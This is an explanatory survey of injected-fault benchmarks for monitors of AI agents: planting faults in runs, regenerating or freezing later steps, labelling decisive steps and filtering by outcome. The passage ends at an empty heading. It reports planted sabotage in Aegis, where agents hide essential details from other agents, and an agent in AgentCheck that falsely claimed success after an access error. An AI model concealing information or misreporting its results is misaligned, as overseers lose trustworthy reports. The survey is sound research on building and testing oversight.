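# Injected-fault benchmarks for agent oversight: planting faults, replaying saved runs and judging the results

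## What a planted fault can tell us about a monitor

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and reading what they return. A run, or trajectory, is the ordered record of one attempt at a task, and each message, tool call or tool result in it is a step. A monitor is a model, classifier or rule that checks whether something went wrong in a run, either finished or still in progress. In an injected-fault benchmark, the experimenter tests a monitor by deliberately changing something in a run, such as an argument in a tool call or a value in a tool's reply, recording the place and kind of change, and checking whether the monitor detects it.

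For example, a customer-service agent might handle a refund in nine steps. At step 1 a customer asks for her money back, at step 2 the agent queries the order database, and at step 3 it reads the order. The item cost 40 euros, but the experimenter has changed the price in the database's reply to 400. In steps 4 to 6 the agent checks the return deadline and the customer's payment method, neither of which depends on the price. At step 7 it issues a refund of 400 euros, at step 8 the payment system confirms the refund, and at step 9 the agent closes the ticket. The agent hides nothing and acts sensibly given the wrong price it read.

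A monitor here has to decide whether the run contains a fault or will fail, which is called detection. It also has to name the step where the fault entered or, in a system of several agents, the agent responsible, which is called localisation. A rule that flags every refund above 300 euros would detect the problem in this run but would point at step 7, four steps after the price went wrong.

The altered price is a fault, and the overpaid refund is a failure, meaning that the run did not achieve its task. A run can contain a fault and still succeed, as this one would have if the agent had compared the order with the original card payment at step 5 and found 40 euros there. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write software through the command line and found that 71% of the 610 successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In such a run, a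 monitor can correctly report a fault and also correctly predict success. Runs also fail without anyone interfering, and these natural failures are the ones a monitor's users care about.

### Which step is the faulty one

Three answers are defensible for the refund run. The fault entered at step 3. The agent first relied on it at step 7, when it turned the price into a payment. If the shop can cancel a refund while the ticket is open, the agent's last chance to correct the fault was at step 9, when it closed the ticket instead of cancelling the payment. The answers can coincide. If the money leaves the shop's account at once, the last chance to correct the fault is at step 7. If the database had returned the right price and the agent had typed 400 into the refund form, the fault would have entered at step 7 too.

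Much of the research on agent failures relies on a definition of a decisive mistake from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs with human labels. Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. τ′ is the same run with the action at step t replaced by a correct one, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps following on correctly. The mistake at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. Several steps in a run may meet this condition, so Zhang and colleagues label the earliest as the decisive one.

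Correcting the price at step 3 would have saved the refund run, and so would entering 40 at step 7 or cancelling the payment at step 9. All three pass the counterfactual test, so step 3 is chosen only because the definition prefers the earliest. But the definition concerns the actions of agents, and step 3 is a reply from a database. On a strict reading, no agent made a mistake there, and the label would move to whichever later action an annotator thinks a more careful agent would have taken differently. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the same test but lets a step contain a response from the environment, which suits corrupted tool results better.

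Other researchers divide the idea of a faulty step differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the decisive step from the origin, the earliest step at which the state of the task deviated in a way that led to the failure. It compares its annotators' origins with the human labels for 88 Who&When runs, treating an origin before the decisive step as compatible with the label and only a later one as a real disagreement. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, distinguishes the step where an error becomes visible from the earlier step to which the agent should rewind and choose again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains why such distinctions matter in practice. One agent may introduce an error, a second may act reasonably on the corrupted state, and a third may expose the defect, so blaming the last visible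 error "confuses detection with cause".

For each of 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, the point of no return (after which they saw no recovery), and the first observable sign of trouble. They counted each turn of the agent, including its reasoning and action, as one step. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half had passed the point of no return by about step 12, but it took until about step 16 for half to show a visible sign. The time to recover within a single run was often shorter than these figures suggest. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

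In one of their cases, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and started building a website in the wrong place. The annotators put the point of no return at step 6, but nothing looked wrong until step 23, when a command to save the finished work returned an error. A monitor that flagged step 23 would have found the symptom. A benchmark could hardly mark that answer right or wrong without specifying which moment the monitor should identify.

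### Why researchers plant faults

Natural failures are easy to collect, but labeling them takes experts many hours. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, because they had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the web pages it had visited. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and Zhang and colleagues settled those cases by discussion. *DoVer* (2025) re-annotated some of the same runs and found 14 with uncertain labels. One reason was that an agent may abandon an approach and start again, and each attempt can contain its own decisive error.

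How much annotators disagree depends a good deal on the question they answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had marked, and 56.1% had a single vote. The paper treats this disagreement as a property of the failures themselves, because one analyst expects the agent to search the web first and another accepts a solution in code, so they see different steps as wrong. But the experts also had no guidance on which point of view to adopt, and an expert who may mark any number of steps has more room to differ than one who must choose a single step.

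Annotators have agreed more when asked narrower questions. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators named one responsible agent and one decisive step per run. Before discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two annotators marked only the first incorrect step, whether or not it made the run fail, and reached 0.73 on a similar scale, Cohen's kappa. Zhao and colleagues report even higher values, from 0.78 to 0.94, but their two annotators worked from a draft written by a language model, which may have drawn them towards the same answer.

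Using models instead of human annotators makes labelling cheaper, but the root-cause step is still hard to identify. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models from different companies each named the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. The remaining 384, about a quarter, went to manual review. Even a unanimous answer could be wrong, since it shows only that the models interpreted the run in the same way.

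Planting a fault removes the need to trace and label it afterwards. The experimenter who changed 40 to 400 at step 3 already knows where the wrong price came from, and can produce the same kind of fault in a thousand other orders. The experimenter can also keep a clean twin, a run of the same task under the same conditions without the fault, to check whether the monitor raises the alarm over ordinary refunds too.

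The experimenter knows where the planted fault entered and what kind it was, but not whether it caused the failure. The agent may have made its own mistakes in the same run, and a monitor that reports one of those is not necessarily wrong. If the answer key contains only the step where the fault entered, a monitor that names any other step is scored as wrong, even if a developer would have found that answer useful.

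Even collections of "natural" failures can involve some interference. For *TRAIL*, a set of 148 annotated runs, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) limited the length of their coding agent's output and gave it instructions that forced it to explore, to bring out more errors. They did not choose the step at which an error would occur, so they still needed people to find it.

### From seeded bugs to chaos engineering

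Planting faults is a much older practice than language models, and one early form tested human monitors. The operators of SAGE, an American air-defence system, sat for hours in front of radar screens on which very little happened. The system inserted artificial aircraft, which kept the operators alert and gave a running measure of their performance. Around 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* that programmers might hunt for planted bugs in the same way.

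Harlan Mills of IBM used planted bugs for a different purpose, to estimate how many real ones a program contained. A report for the US Air Force, Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), traces the idea to Mills's internal memoranda and, behind them, to the methods by which biologists count fish and game. The US National Bureau of Standards, or NBS, set out the calculation in its Special Publication 500-75 (1981). Insert S known errors into a program and let a tester work on it. If the tester finds K of the planted errors and I others, the estimated number of natural errors is

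E = I × S / K.

Suppose the experimenter plants 20 faults, and the tester finds 15 of them along with 30 natural ones. The tester has found 75% of the planted faults. If the tester has also found 75% of the natural faults, there are 20 × 30 / 15 = 40 natural faults in total, and 10 are still to be found.

This estimate is fragile because the numbers are small. If the tester had found one more planted fault, the estimate would have fallen to 37.5, and with one fewer it would have risen to about 43. NBS also gives a formula from Mills for when the tester finds all the planted errors. If the tester has found no more than E natural errors, the confidence that the program holds no more than E is S / (S + E + 1). A tester who found all 20 planted faults and 30 natural ones could therefore be only 39% confident (20/51) that no others remained. The method works best with many planted errors and few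 natural ones.

The formula also assumes that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find, and a larger sample does not correct the error when they are not. If the tester finds a share p of the planted faults and a share q of the natural ones, the true number of natural faults is I/q but the formula gives I/p, so the estimate is q/p times the true number. For example, if the tester finds 75% of the planted faults but only 37.5% of the natural ones, the 30 natural faults found come from a population of 80, but the formula gives 40. The Air Force report doubted that all errors were equally easy to find, since some seem to turn up for any tester while others are consistently hard to find. A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), compares the mistake to estimating the number of trout in a lake by tagging and catching chub. It adds that the estimate is no longer justified if the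 tester designs tests specifically to catch the planted faults, as an angler might use special bait for chub.

A monitor benchmark's headline result is usually p, the share of planted faults that the monitor caught. The benchmark's users need to know q, the share of natural faults the monitor would catch. The result applies to natural faults only to the extent that planted faults resemble them, and later studies have begun to examine how alike the two kinds are.

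In the late 1970s Richard Hamlet and, independently, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward developed a way to grade tests using planted bugs, now known as mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change such as "<" in place of "<=", and runs the same tests on every copy. A test "kills" a copy, or mutant, when the copy gives a different result from the original program. The grade is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. In an example from the chapter *Fault-Based Testing*, a set of tests kills one of four mutants, but one of the survivors behaves exactly like the original, so the grade is one in three. No general procedure can identify every such mutant. *Fault-Based Testing* also warns against mutants that almost any test would expose, because they are poor models of the bugs that survive into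 real programs.

Mutation testing has its own version of the equal-ease assumption. Its inventors assumed that competent programmers write almost correct programs, so real bugs are small, and that tests which catch small bugs will also catch complicated ones. NBS stressed that neither assumption could be proved and that both needed empirical support across a wide variety of programs.

Hardware engineers use the method closest to altering the refund. They corrupt the state of a running system without changing its design, by forcing a pin on a chip to 0 or 1, exposing the chip to heavy-ion radiation, or using software to overwrite values in memory. They call the corruption a fault and the act of introducing it fault injection, and they use it to test whether the system tolerates the fault. Changing a price on its way from a database to an agent is the same kind of intervention, because it corrupts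 only the information passing between the shop's software and the agent, and leaves the software and the agent's instructions unchanged.

Chaos engineering, which began with Netflix's Simian Army tools, moved fault injection into live services, where engineers cause failures on purpose to check that the service survives. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied the idea to language-model agents that book travel, arrange meetings and answer support tickets. It injects timeouts, rate limits and incomplete replies into the agents' tool calls. The simpler of the two agent designs recovered from 38 of 47 faults. The benchmark has no monitor, and it scores an agent by whether the booking or ticket ends up in the right state. An agent that retries after a timeout and completes the booking passes, but a monitor reading the same run would still have to report the timeout and the step at which it occurred.

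## How a fault is planted in a run

In the refund run, the experimenter changed the price to 400 euros in the database's reply. The experimenter could have caused the same overpayment by rewriting the agent's message at step 7 to ask for a refund of 400, or by changing the number after the agent sent its request and before the payment system received it. An infrastructure fault could also spoil the run without introducing a wrong number, for example if the database timed out or the software sent the agent's request to the wrong tool. How the saved run looks to a monitor depends equally on which of these changes the experimenter makes and on what happens to the steps after it.

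### Freezing or regenerating the later steps

In an example of a clean run, the database returns a price of 40 euros at step 3, the agent refunds 40 euros at step 7, and the payment system confirms 40 euros at step 8. An experimenter editing only the saved log can change the price at step 3 to 400 euros and leave the rest unchanged. The log now shows the agent reading a price of 400 euros and refunding 40. The customer received the right amount, so the run contains a fault but no failure. A reader who trusts the log would probably say that the agent went wrong at step 7 by refunding too little, but the answer key lists step 3 as the location of the fault.

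Editing step 7 causes a different problem. The agent now requests a refund of 400, but at step 8 the payment system still confirms 40. A monitor could find the fault by comparing these two steps, without looking up what the item cost. In a real overpayment, the request and the confirmation would match, and the monitor would have to go back to step 3 to find the error.

With most frozen edits, either a later step depended on the changed value, so the frozen log is inconsistent with the change, or no later step did, so the change could hardly have made the run fail. An edit to the last step, such as a false closing message to the customer at step 9, avoids both problems because nothing follows it. Freezing is still attractive for some purposes because it takes almost no effort, needs no working copy of the shop's systems, and produces a planted run that differs from its clean version at exactly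 one step.

The alternative is to restore the run to step 3, supply the price of 400 euros, and let the agent continue. The agent then produces new steps 4 to 9 that fit the price it read, but the experimenter no longer controls them. The agent may refund 400 euros, as the experimenter intended. It may catch the error by checking the card payment and refund the right amount. Or it may misread the return deadline at step 4 and refuse the refund, so that the run fails for a reason unrelated to the price.

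Experimenters who regenerate the later steps usually keep only the runs that fail. This removes the recoveries but leaves the accidents in. Suppose the experimenter plants the wrong price in 100 runs. In 10 of them the agent misreads the deadline and refuses the refund. In the other 90 it notices the wrong price 30 times and overpays 60 times. Seventy runs fail, the price is responsible for 60 of them, and one label in seven is therefore wrong. More generally, if a is the share of runs that fail for an unrelated reason and f is the share that fail for any reason, the share of wrong labels among the retained runs is

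a / f.

A more careful agent makes this worse. If it notices the wrong price in 80 of the 90 runs, only 20 runs fail, and half of those are mislabeled. As agents get better at repairing planted faults, unrelated mistakes cause a larger share of the failed runs that the experimenter keeps, unless those mistakes become rarer at the same pace.

Keeping only failures also narrows what the benchmark can measure. A monitor should report the wrong price even in the 30 runs where the agent noticed it in time, but those runs have been discarded.

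### Faults in the agent's own step

The most direct way to plant a mistake in an agent's step is to overwrite the step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgenTracer*, starting from successful runs of six multi-agent systems on tasks ranging from programming and mathematics to general questions that require tools. They drew several steps at random from each run. At the first step drawn, the language model DeepSeek-R1 replaced the agent's action with a corrupted one, and the system continued from there. If the run failed, they labelled that step and its agent as the decisive error and moved to the next run. If it succeeded, they tried the next step drawn.

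The label rests on a comparison with the original run. The system succeeded with the original action at the chosen step and failed with the corrupted one, which is the counterfactual test for a decisive mistake in reverse. But each side of the comparison has only one run, so the failure may be due to chance, and trying several steps makes a chance failure more likely. Suppose five corrupted actions are all harmless, and each regenerated run has an independent 10% chance of failing anyway. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the first to fail would enter the dataset with a harmless action labelled as the cause. The finished dataset holds over 2,000 labelled runs, including some natural failures that the researchers labelled by replaying the run with corrected actions.

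A successful run may already contain a repaired mistake, as most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied did. Planting a fault in such a run gives it two faults, but the answer key lists only the planted one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, built AFTraj-2K, a collection of about 2,300 successful and failed runs in programming, mathematics and general agent tasks. They planted faults in a successful run only if its answer strictly matched the reference, it had no invalid tool calls, and a language model judged that each turn stayed in line with its declared sub-goal. They then picked a category of fault and a turn other than the first or last. A model wrote a faulty version of that turn from the conversation up to that point, and the system generated the rest of the run.

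AFTraj-2K excludes planted runs that succeeded and those in which the chosen turn had not changed. The second check catches cases where a model was told to write a faulty turn but repeated the original. The dataset also includes successful runs with no planted fault, so unlike a collection of only failures, it can be used to measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm. It includes natural failures as well. To identify the decisive step in these, some calls to a language model proposed a step and others voted on whether the proposal held up.

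In both procedures, a model instructed to make a mistake writes the faulty step and may use words the original agent would not have used. An experimenter who wants the mistake in the agent's own words can instead change what the agent reads.

Who&When Pro, Liu and colleagues' much larger successor to Who&When, works this way. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, covering text, images and video. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), the experimenter adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and execution resumes after that step. *ReCast* reports that the collection keeps only the interventions that turn a success into a failure. Each label gives the responsible agent, the decisive step and one of 18 kinds of error. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro has no test of live prediction under a limit on false alarms, because every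 run is a failure.

The added instruction fully describes the mistake, so a monitor must not see it. Even with the instruction hidden, interrupting the run can leave a trace in the log. Xu and Gao examined 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the planted step, with none in the resumed steps. In smolagents, another system in the collection, the reasoning continues to the final step in almost every run. The experimenters planted the errors in both systems by the same method, so the gap in ALFAgent's logs seems to come from the way its runs resumed.

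Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, used both altered inputs and overwritten outputs. They first collected tasks that a multi-agent system could solve with the model's temperature set to 0 and the random seed fixed, to reduce randomness as far as possible. For each task they drew up several injection plans. Each plan lists one or more agents and the errors each should commit, chosen from 14 types that other researchers had derived from more than 150 natural failures.

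The system then attempts the task again. Each time an agent on the list takes its turn, a second language model, the manipulator, either rewrites the agent's input before it acts or replaces its output afterwards. The other agents respond to the resulting output. A wrapper around each agent intercepts its input and output, so the multi-agent system's own code doesn't change. If the run fails, Kong and colleagues keep it and use the injection plan as its label.

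This label lists the agents and types of error but not the step, since the manipulator may interfere with the same agent several times. It also usually lists more than one error. The 9,533 runs contain 24,843 planted errors, about 2.6 per run, and in the MacNet system the manipulator targeted an average of 3.6 of the four agents. When such a run fails, the planted errors were together enough to cause the failure, but some of them may not have contributed. The answer key still includes agents whose planted errors made no difference.

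The share of planned injections that made the run fail varied widely between systems. It was 76.5% in LLM-Debate, where three agents argue towards a common answer, and 34.1% in DyLAN, where the links between agents change during the run. Kong and colleagues suggest that DyLAN's agents may be better at correcting one another. By the formula above, accidental failures would make a larger share of DyLAN's labels wrong. If a hypothetical 5% of runs failed for unrelated reasons, about 7% of the labels in LLM-Debate and about 15% of those in DyLAN would be wrong. The fixed seed and zero temperature are meant to keep such failures rare, because a system that gives the same output for the same input should solve the same task again when nobody interferes.

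*Aegis* requires the manipulator's injection to be "subtle enough to pass initial review but strong enough to cause failure", yet its descriptions of individual errors call for endless repetition, complete loss of memory or the removal of every check. One of the 14 error types, which accounts for 1,713 of the planted errors (about 7%), makes the agent hide essential details from the other agents. That is sabotage, so a test of whether a monitor catches honest mistakes would be better without those cases.

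In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) copied the pattern of a mistake that people had already found, rather than asking a model to invent one. They matched each successful run with the most similar run in which human annotators had labelled an error. GPT-5 then read both runs and wrote a plan, which had to place the error at a step resembling the one where the original error occurred and trace its likely effects on later steps. They used a second prompt to have GPT-5 rewrite only the message at that step, with instructions to keep the agent's style and formatting, stay within what the agent could plausibly do, and check that the change would lead to a wrong final answer.

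For the refund run, the human-labelled failure might be that an agent booked a hotel at the price for the whole group when the customer wanted the price per person. GPT-5 would look for a comparable moment, perhaps step 7, and have the agent refund a whole order when the customer had returned one item. Mistakes planted this way are less arbitrary than multiplying a price by ten, but they can only be as varied as the labelled failures that supply the patterns.

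Yu and colleagues do not state whether the agents run again after the message is rewritten. They do separate runs in which the planted error changed the final answer from runs in which it did not. This suggests that the agents ran again, because if the later turns were left unchanged, the answer could change only if the rewritten message contained it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which uses the resulting 2,226 runs to compare monitors, describes all of them as failures. Whether the agents ran again matters because the planted errors tend to come fairly early. In the 578 runs that answer HotpotQA questions, the average run has 12.8 turns, and more than six of them follow the labelled turn. If those later turns were left unchanged, about half of the average log could contradict the planted error.

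A language model can also write the entire failed run. *StepFinder* (2026) gives a model a real failed run and asks for another with the same question, correct answer and team of agents, but different reasoning and a different root cause. The model supplies the label along with the run. *StepFinder* used the 4,168 runs produced this way to train a method for locating errors, not to test one.

A run that a model writes in one go can be consistent from start to finish. A frozen edit, which changes one step of a saved run and leaves the later steps as they were, doesn't guarantee this. But the tool results in a fully written run are only as reliable as the model's guesses. In a refund run, the model would have to invent the reply from the database, the card payment and the bank's confirmation, because no shop ever processed the order. The claim that the labelled step caused the failure is also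 part of the model's story. An experimenter could not test that claim by correcting the step and running the system again unless someone first built a simulated shop that matched the story.

### Faults between the agent and its tools

Experimenters can also leave the agent's step unchanged and alter the messages between the agent and a tool. Suppose the agent correctly requests a refund of 40 euros at step 7, and software between the agent and the payment system changes the amount to 400. The new value has to satisfy the tool's schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The payment system will accept 400 because it is a valid amount. It would reject the words "four hundred" and return a visible error, which is a different fault from a silent overpayment.

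Suppose an agent requests a payment of 40 at step 7, and the experimenter changes the amount to 400 before the request reaches the payment system. The monitor's view depends on where the request is logged. If the log records the request as the agent wrote it, step 7 shows 40 and the confirmation at step 8 shows 400. If the log records the request as the payment system received it, both steps show 400, and the only remaining sign of the change is that the agent's reasoning mentions 40. In both cases, a label that places the fault at step 7 is correct, but a label that also names the agent as responsible is wrong, because the experimenter changed the amount after the agent wrote the request.

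Changing the tool's reply, as in the original refund example, avoids that ambiguity. The agent receives a wrong price, and everything it does afterwards is its own response. The label marks the step that contains the altered reply. If the agent continues live, its later steps fit the altered price and are in its own words, so the log may show no sign of tampering unless the true price appears elsewhere, such as in the card payment. If it doesn't, no monitor could detect the fault from the log alone.

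*AgentCheck* (2026) is a workbench for testing agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. It gives different agents identical, fixed tool responses, some of them faulty, so that differences in the results come from the agents. Five agents scored between 77 and 105 out of 120. All five did worst on replies that were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty but arrived without an error code. The best agent overall, which ran on a DeepSeek model, scored 29 out of 40 on these silent faults and 76 out of 80 on everything else. The weakest, which ran on a Llama model, scored 13 and 64.

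In one scenario, the agents had to give India's current population, but the tool returned the figure from the 2011 census. Three of the five agents presented it as current, while the other two read the year field and returned the latest figure. After a 403 (access forbidden) error, the DeepSeek agent investigated for several steps before reporting the problem, while a weaker agent claimed to have succeeded.

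When a benchmark keeps only failed runs, the choice of fault affects which runs remain. If it plants equal numbers of error codes and stale values, capable agents will deal with most of the error codes, so most of the remaining runs will contain stale values. A weaker agent would produce a different mixture, so two collections built from the same list of faults may differ in difficulty simply because different agents produced the runs.

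Fixed responses are also a compromise between freezing and regenerating, since the agent runs live but receives recorded replies. This works well for tools that only look things up, but it is harder with tools that act. If the experimenter replays the replies from the clean refund run and changes only the price, the agent will ask for a refund of 400 and the recorded confirmation will still be for 40. Someone has to write a new confirmation or let a simulated payment system produce one. Similarly, if the altered price leads the agent to ask a question it never asked in the clean run, there is no recorded answer to return.

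### Faults in the infrastructure

Some failures, such as the timeouts that Gupta's ReliabilityBench plants in an agent's tool calls, have little to do with the content of any message. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) extends the idea to other connections in five agent systems. It places interceptors wherever an agent calls a tool, a language model, another agent or a guardrail (a check that can approve or block an action). The interceptors are in the same places in all five systems and do not change the agents' own logic.

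To plant a fault, the experimenter specifies a connection, a condition and an operation. The condition is the input, or the call in the sequence, that triggers the fault. The operation may delay a response, raise an error, corrupt or inflate a message, repeat a call, overturn the guardrail's decision or send a task to the wrong agent. In the refund run, an experimenter could choose the database connection, with the first call as the condition and returning an error instead of a result as the operation. The agent would then read an error message at step 3 and have to decide whether to try again.

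The agent keeps running live after the fault is planted, so the experimenter knows exactly where the fault entered but not what the agent will do next. A repeated call is especially hard to plant cleanly. If the interceptor kept sending the agent back to the order database, the agent might start to behave erratically, and the log would contain both the loop and the agent's confusion about it. The benchmark therefore runs the loop through a call with its own dedicated arguments, separate from the text the model is generating. This produces a series of identical calls that are easy to label and probably also easy to find with a simple counting rule.

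A fault that sends a call to the wrong tool works only if that tool behaves differently from the right one. If the shop keeps two copies of its order database and the interceptor sends the query to the second copy, the agent still reads the same price of 40 euros. The answer key would then record a fault even though nothing in the run went wrong.

Infrastructure faults also test whether the monitor receives the right information. A thirty-second delay at step 3 doesn't change the text of the log, so a monitor that reads only messages cannot find it, however capable it is, but a rule with access to the time of each call could find it immediately. *When Agentic Executions Fail* therefore uses telemetry, the technical records that software produces as it runs. Scores on such faults can be compared with scores from *Aegis* or Who&When Pro only after checking what information each monitor received.

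The answer keys also differ in what they identify. *Aegis* can test whether a monitor finds the faulty agents, but not whether it finds the faulty step. The table lists these differences and the signs of a planted fault that a monitor might detect without checking what the agent did.

| Method | What changes | Later steps | Label | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgenTracer* | A model overwrites one action | The system runs on; only failures stay | Agent and step | Wording of another model |
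| *AgentForesight* (AFTraj-2K) | A model writes one faulty turn | The system runs on; only failures stay among the planted runs | Agent and step | Wording of another model |
| Who&When Pro, as Xu and Gao describe it | An instruction in the prompt at one step | The run resumes; only failures stay | Agent, step and type of error | In ALFAgent, reasoning stops at the planted step |
| *Aegis* | A model rewrites the input or output of chosen agents | The system runs with the interference; only failures stay | Agents and types of error, no step | Extreme behaviour, such as endless repetition |
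| *CORRECT* | GPT-5 rewrites one message after a human-labelled pattern | Apparently regenerated | Agent and step | Contradictions, if any later steps stay frozen |
| *StepFinder* | A model writes a whole new failed run | Part of the same text | Agent and step | Invented tool results |
| *AgentCheck* | A faulty tool response | The agent is live, the tool responses are fixed | The faulty response | An error code, or none if the fault is silent |
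| *When Agentic Executions Fail* | A call to a tool, model, guardrail or other agent | The system runs on | The connection and the call | Errors, delays or identical repeated calls |

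## Checking that a planted fault is a fair test

The answer key for the refund run lists one fault, a wrong price of 400 entered at step 3. Whether this fault is a fair test depends on five conditions. The agent has to be able to complete the refund when no fault is planted. The wrong price has to reach the agent. Step 3 has to be the correct answer to the question the monitor is asked. If the benchmark claims to be about failures, the wrong price also has to affect how the run ends. Something in the run has to show that 400 is wrong, because otherwise a monitor could only guess.

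An experimenter can check all five. Most of the checks discard cases, so they also determine what kinds of runs the benchmark contains.

### Success without the fault

If an agent would have mishandled a refund anyway, its failure after a planted price change is not evidence that the change caused it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted a fault in a task only after the same agent had solved that task without one. Its tasks come from τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a customer played by another language model. It applied the rule separately to each of its five agents, so the agents did not all face the same cases. For a fault that changes an option of an ordered item, such as its size, each agent qualified on 18 to 22 of the 30 cases.

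One successful run without the fault is fairly weak evidence that an agent can reliably complete a task. An agent that completes a certain refund 70% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a one-run check, and it would then fail about 30% of its faulty runs even if the fault had no effect. Repeating the check excludes more of these unreliable tasks. Requiring three successes in a row would admit this refund only about a third of the time and would still admit any task the agent always completes.

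Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, checked saved runs instead of tasks. VERSE is a system that improves an AI agent's prompts and tools by studying the agent's failures. For one experiment, they planted faults in runs that had solved real software issues. They first executed the unmodified run's commands again in a fresh copy of the project, and planted a fault only if the result still passed the project's tests. Without this check, they might have blamed a planted fault for a failure caused by an unstable test.

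Both versions of the check favour tasks that are easy for the agent. Many natural failures happen on tasks that are too hard for it, and a benchmark that starts from successful runs includes few or no such tasks.

### The fault takes effect and the label fits

He et al. count a run as triggered when the change has taken effect and the agent has received the false information. Of their 1,191 runs, 1,189 met that condition. They can check this easily because they alter a specific reply or request and can see in their records whether the alteration happened.

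Checking a planted fault is harder when the fault is in the infrastructure, but comparison with a fault-free run helps. *When Agentic Executions Fail* pairs each of its 250 faulty runs with a fault-free run of the same input, and an automated audit checks for a specific difference between the two. For example, an overloaded context must produce an output more than 1.3 times the size of the clean one, and a planted loop must produce at least three calls to the same tool with the same input. When a case failed the audit, the researchers repaired the injection mechanism and kept the case, because dropping it would have biased the collection towards faults that are easy to see.

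The audit could not fix every case. When a delay of about 15 seconds was planted on a tool call, the recorded time was a median of 15.0 seconds longer than in the clean twin. When the same delay was planted on a request from one agent to another, the difference ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer, because the recorded time also includes the second agent's work. The researchers released these cases anyway and reported the problem. The labels are accurate, but missing such a delay is not necessarily a fault in the monitor.

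The faults in a run can also differ from those planned. Kong and colleagues revise the labels for DyLAN afterwards, presumably because the links between its agents change, so an agent chosen for injection may take no part in the conversation.

The difficult case in *SSCBench* is a fault that blocks a change to a flight reservation while the tool reports success. The agent may then retry the change or make a different change to the same reservation. Some later readings of the reservation will reflect the different change, so not all of them prove that the first change failed. *SSCBench* therefore matches requests by reservation, flights, cabin and payment method, and counts a repeated attempt as the same request only if nothing else has changed the affected field in between.

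They also had people review every case without seeing how the agents had performed. After this review, they replaced 16 of the cases they had first chosen for the fault that changes an item's option. Someone has to judge whether a changed value is wrong for the task, even when a program has confirmed the change.

### What filtering by outcome does

Kong and colleagues keep a run only if it fails after the injection. This provides some evidence that every planted fault in the collection mattered, but it also changes the mixture of faults. The *VERSE* experiment gives an idea of how much. Wang and colleagues made 3,868 valid injections of fifteen kinds into 297 solved runs and executed each altered run again. Of these injections, 35.7% turned a success into a failure.

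The failure rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. Faults in tool calls, logic and code edits caused 44% to 50% of runs to fail, while faults in the context (the information available to the agent) caused only 6.7% to fail. Rates for individual kinds of fault ranged from 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop to 0.4% for cutting the context short.

Suppose an experimenter plants 1,000 faults in tool calls and 1,000 in context, then keeps only the runs that fail. At these rates, between 440 and 500 of the tool-call faults would remain, but only 67 of the context faults. Context faults would fall from half of the set to about one in eight, so a monitor that was poor at noticing them would see little effect on its overall score.

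The same shift appears in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues later used to test diagnoses. Six of the fifteen kinds of fault account for 78% of these 1,354 runs. Duplicated retries alone account for 18%, although they can have been only about 6% or 7% of the original injections, since 99.2% of the runs with that fault failed.

These rates are specific to one way of continuing the run. In the replays Wang and colleagues describe, the recorded commands run again in order, and the agent takes over only after the last one. The agent had chosen those commands in a run without the fault, so it had little opportunity to react to the fault. This may partly explain the low rate for context faults, since a recorded command does the same thing however much of the conversation is missing. If the agent had continued live from the altered step, missing context might have done more damage, and a broken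 tool call might have done less because the agent could have tried again.

In 780 injections of three pairs of faults, planting two faults at once made 81.0% of runs fail, and each pair caused a higher failure rate than either of its faults alone. This does not show that the faults reinforced each other, because two faults that each independently make half of the runs fail would together make 75% fail. Experimenters who discard successful runs can discard fewer by planting several faults in each run, as in *Aegis*.

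Selecting by outcome also removes the runs in which the agent recovered, where the mistake may well be easiest to find, since the agent found it. Combined with a requirement for clean success, this filter leaves only tasks the agent can do and faults it can't recover from, a narrower selection than natural failures come from.

An experimenter can avoid this by keeping every run in which the fault was triggered and labelling the outcome separately. *When Agentic Executions Fail* keeps its faulty runs whatever their outcome. Some of its faults may therefore have made no difference to the result, so scores on the whole collection measure whether a monitor notices faults. Testing whether the monitor explains failures requires scoring it on the failed runs alone.

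### Does the run contain any evidence?

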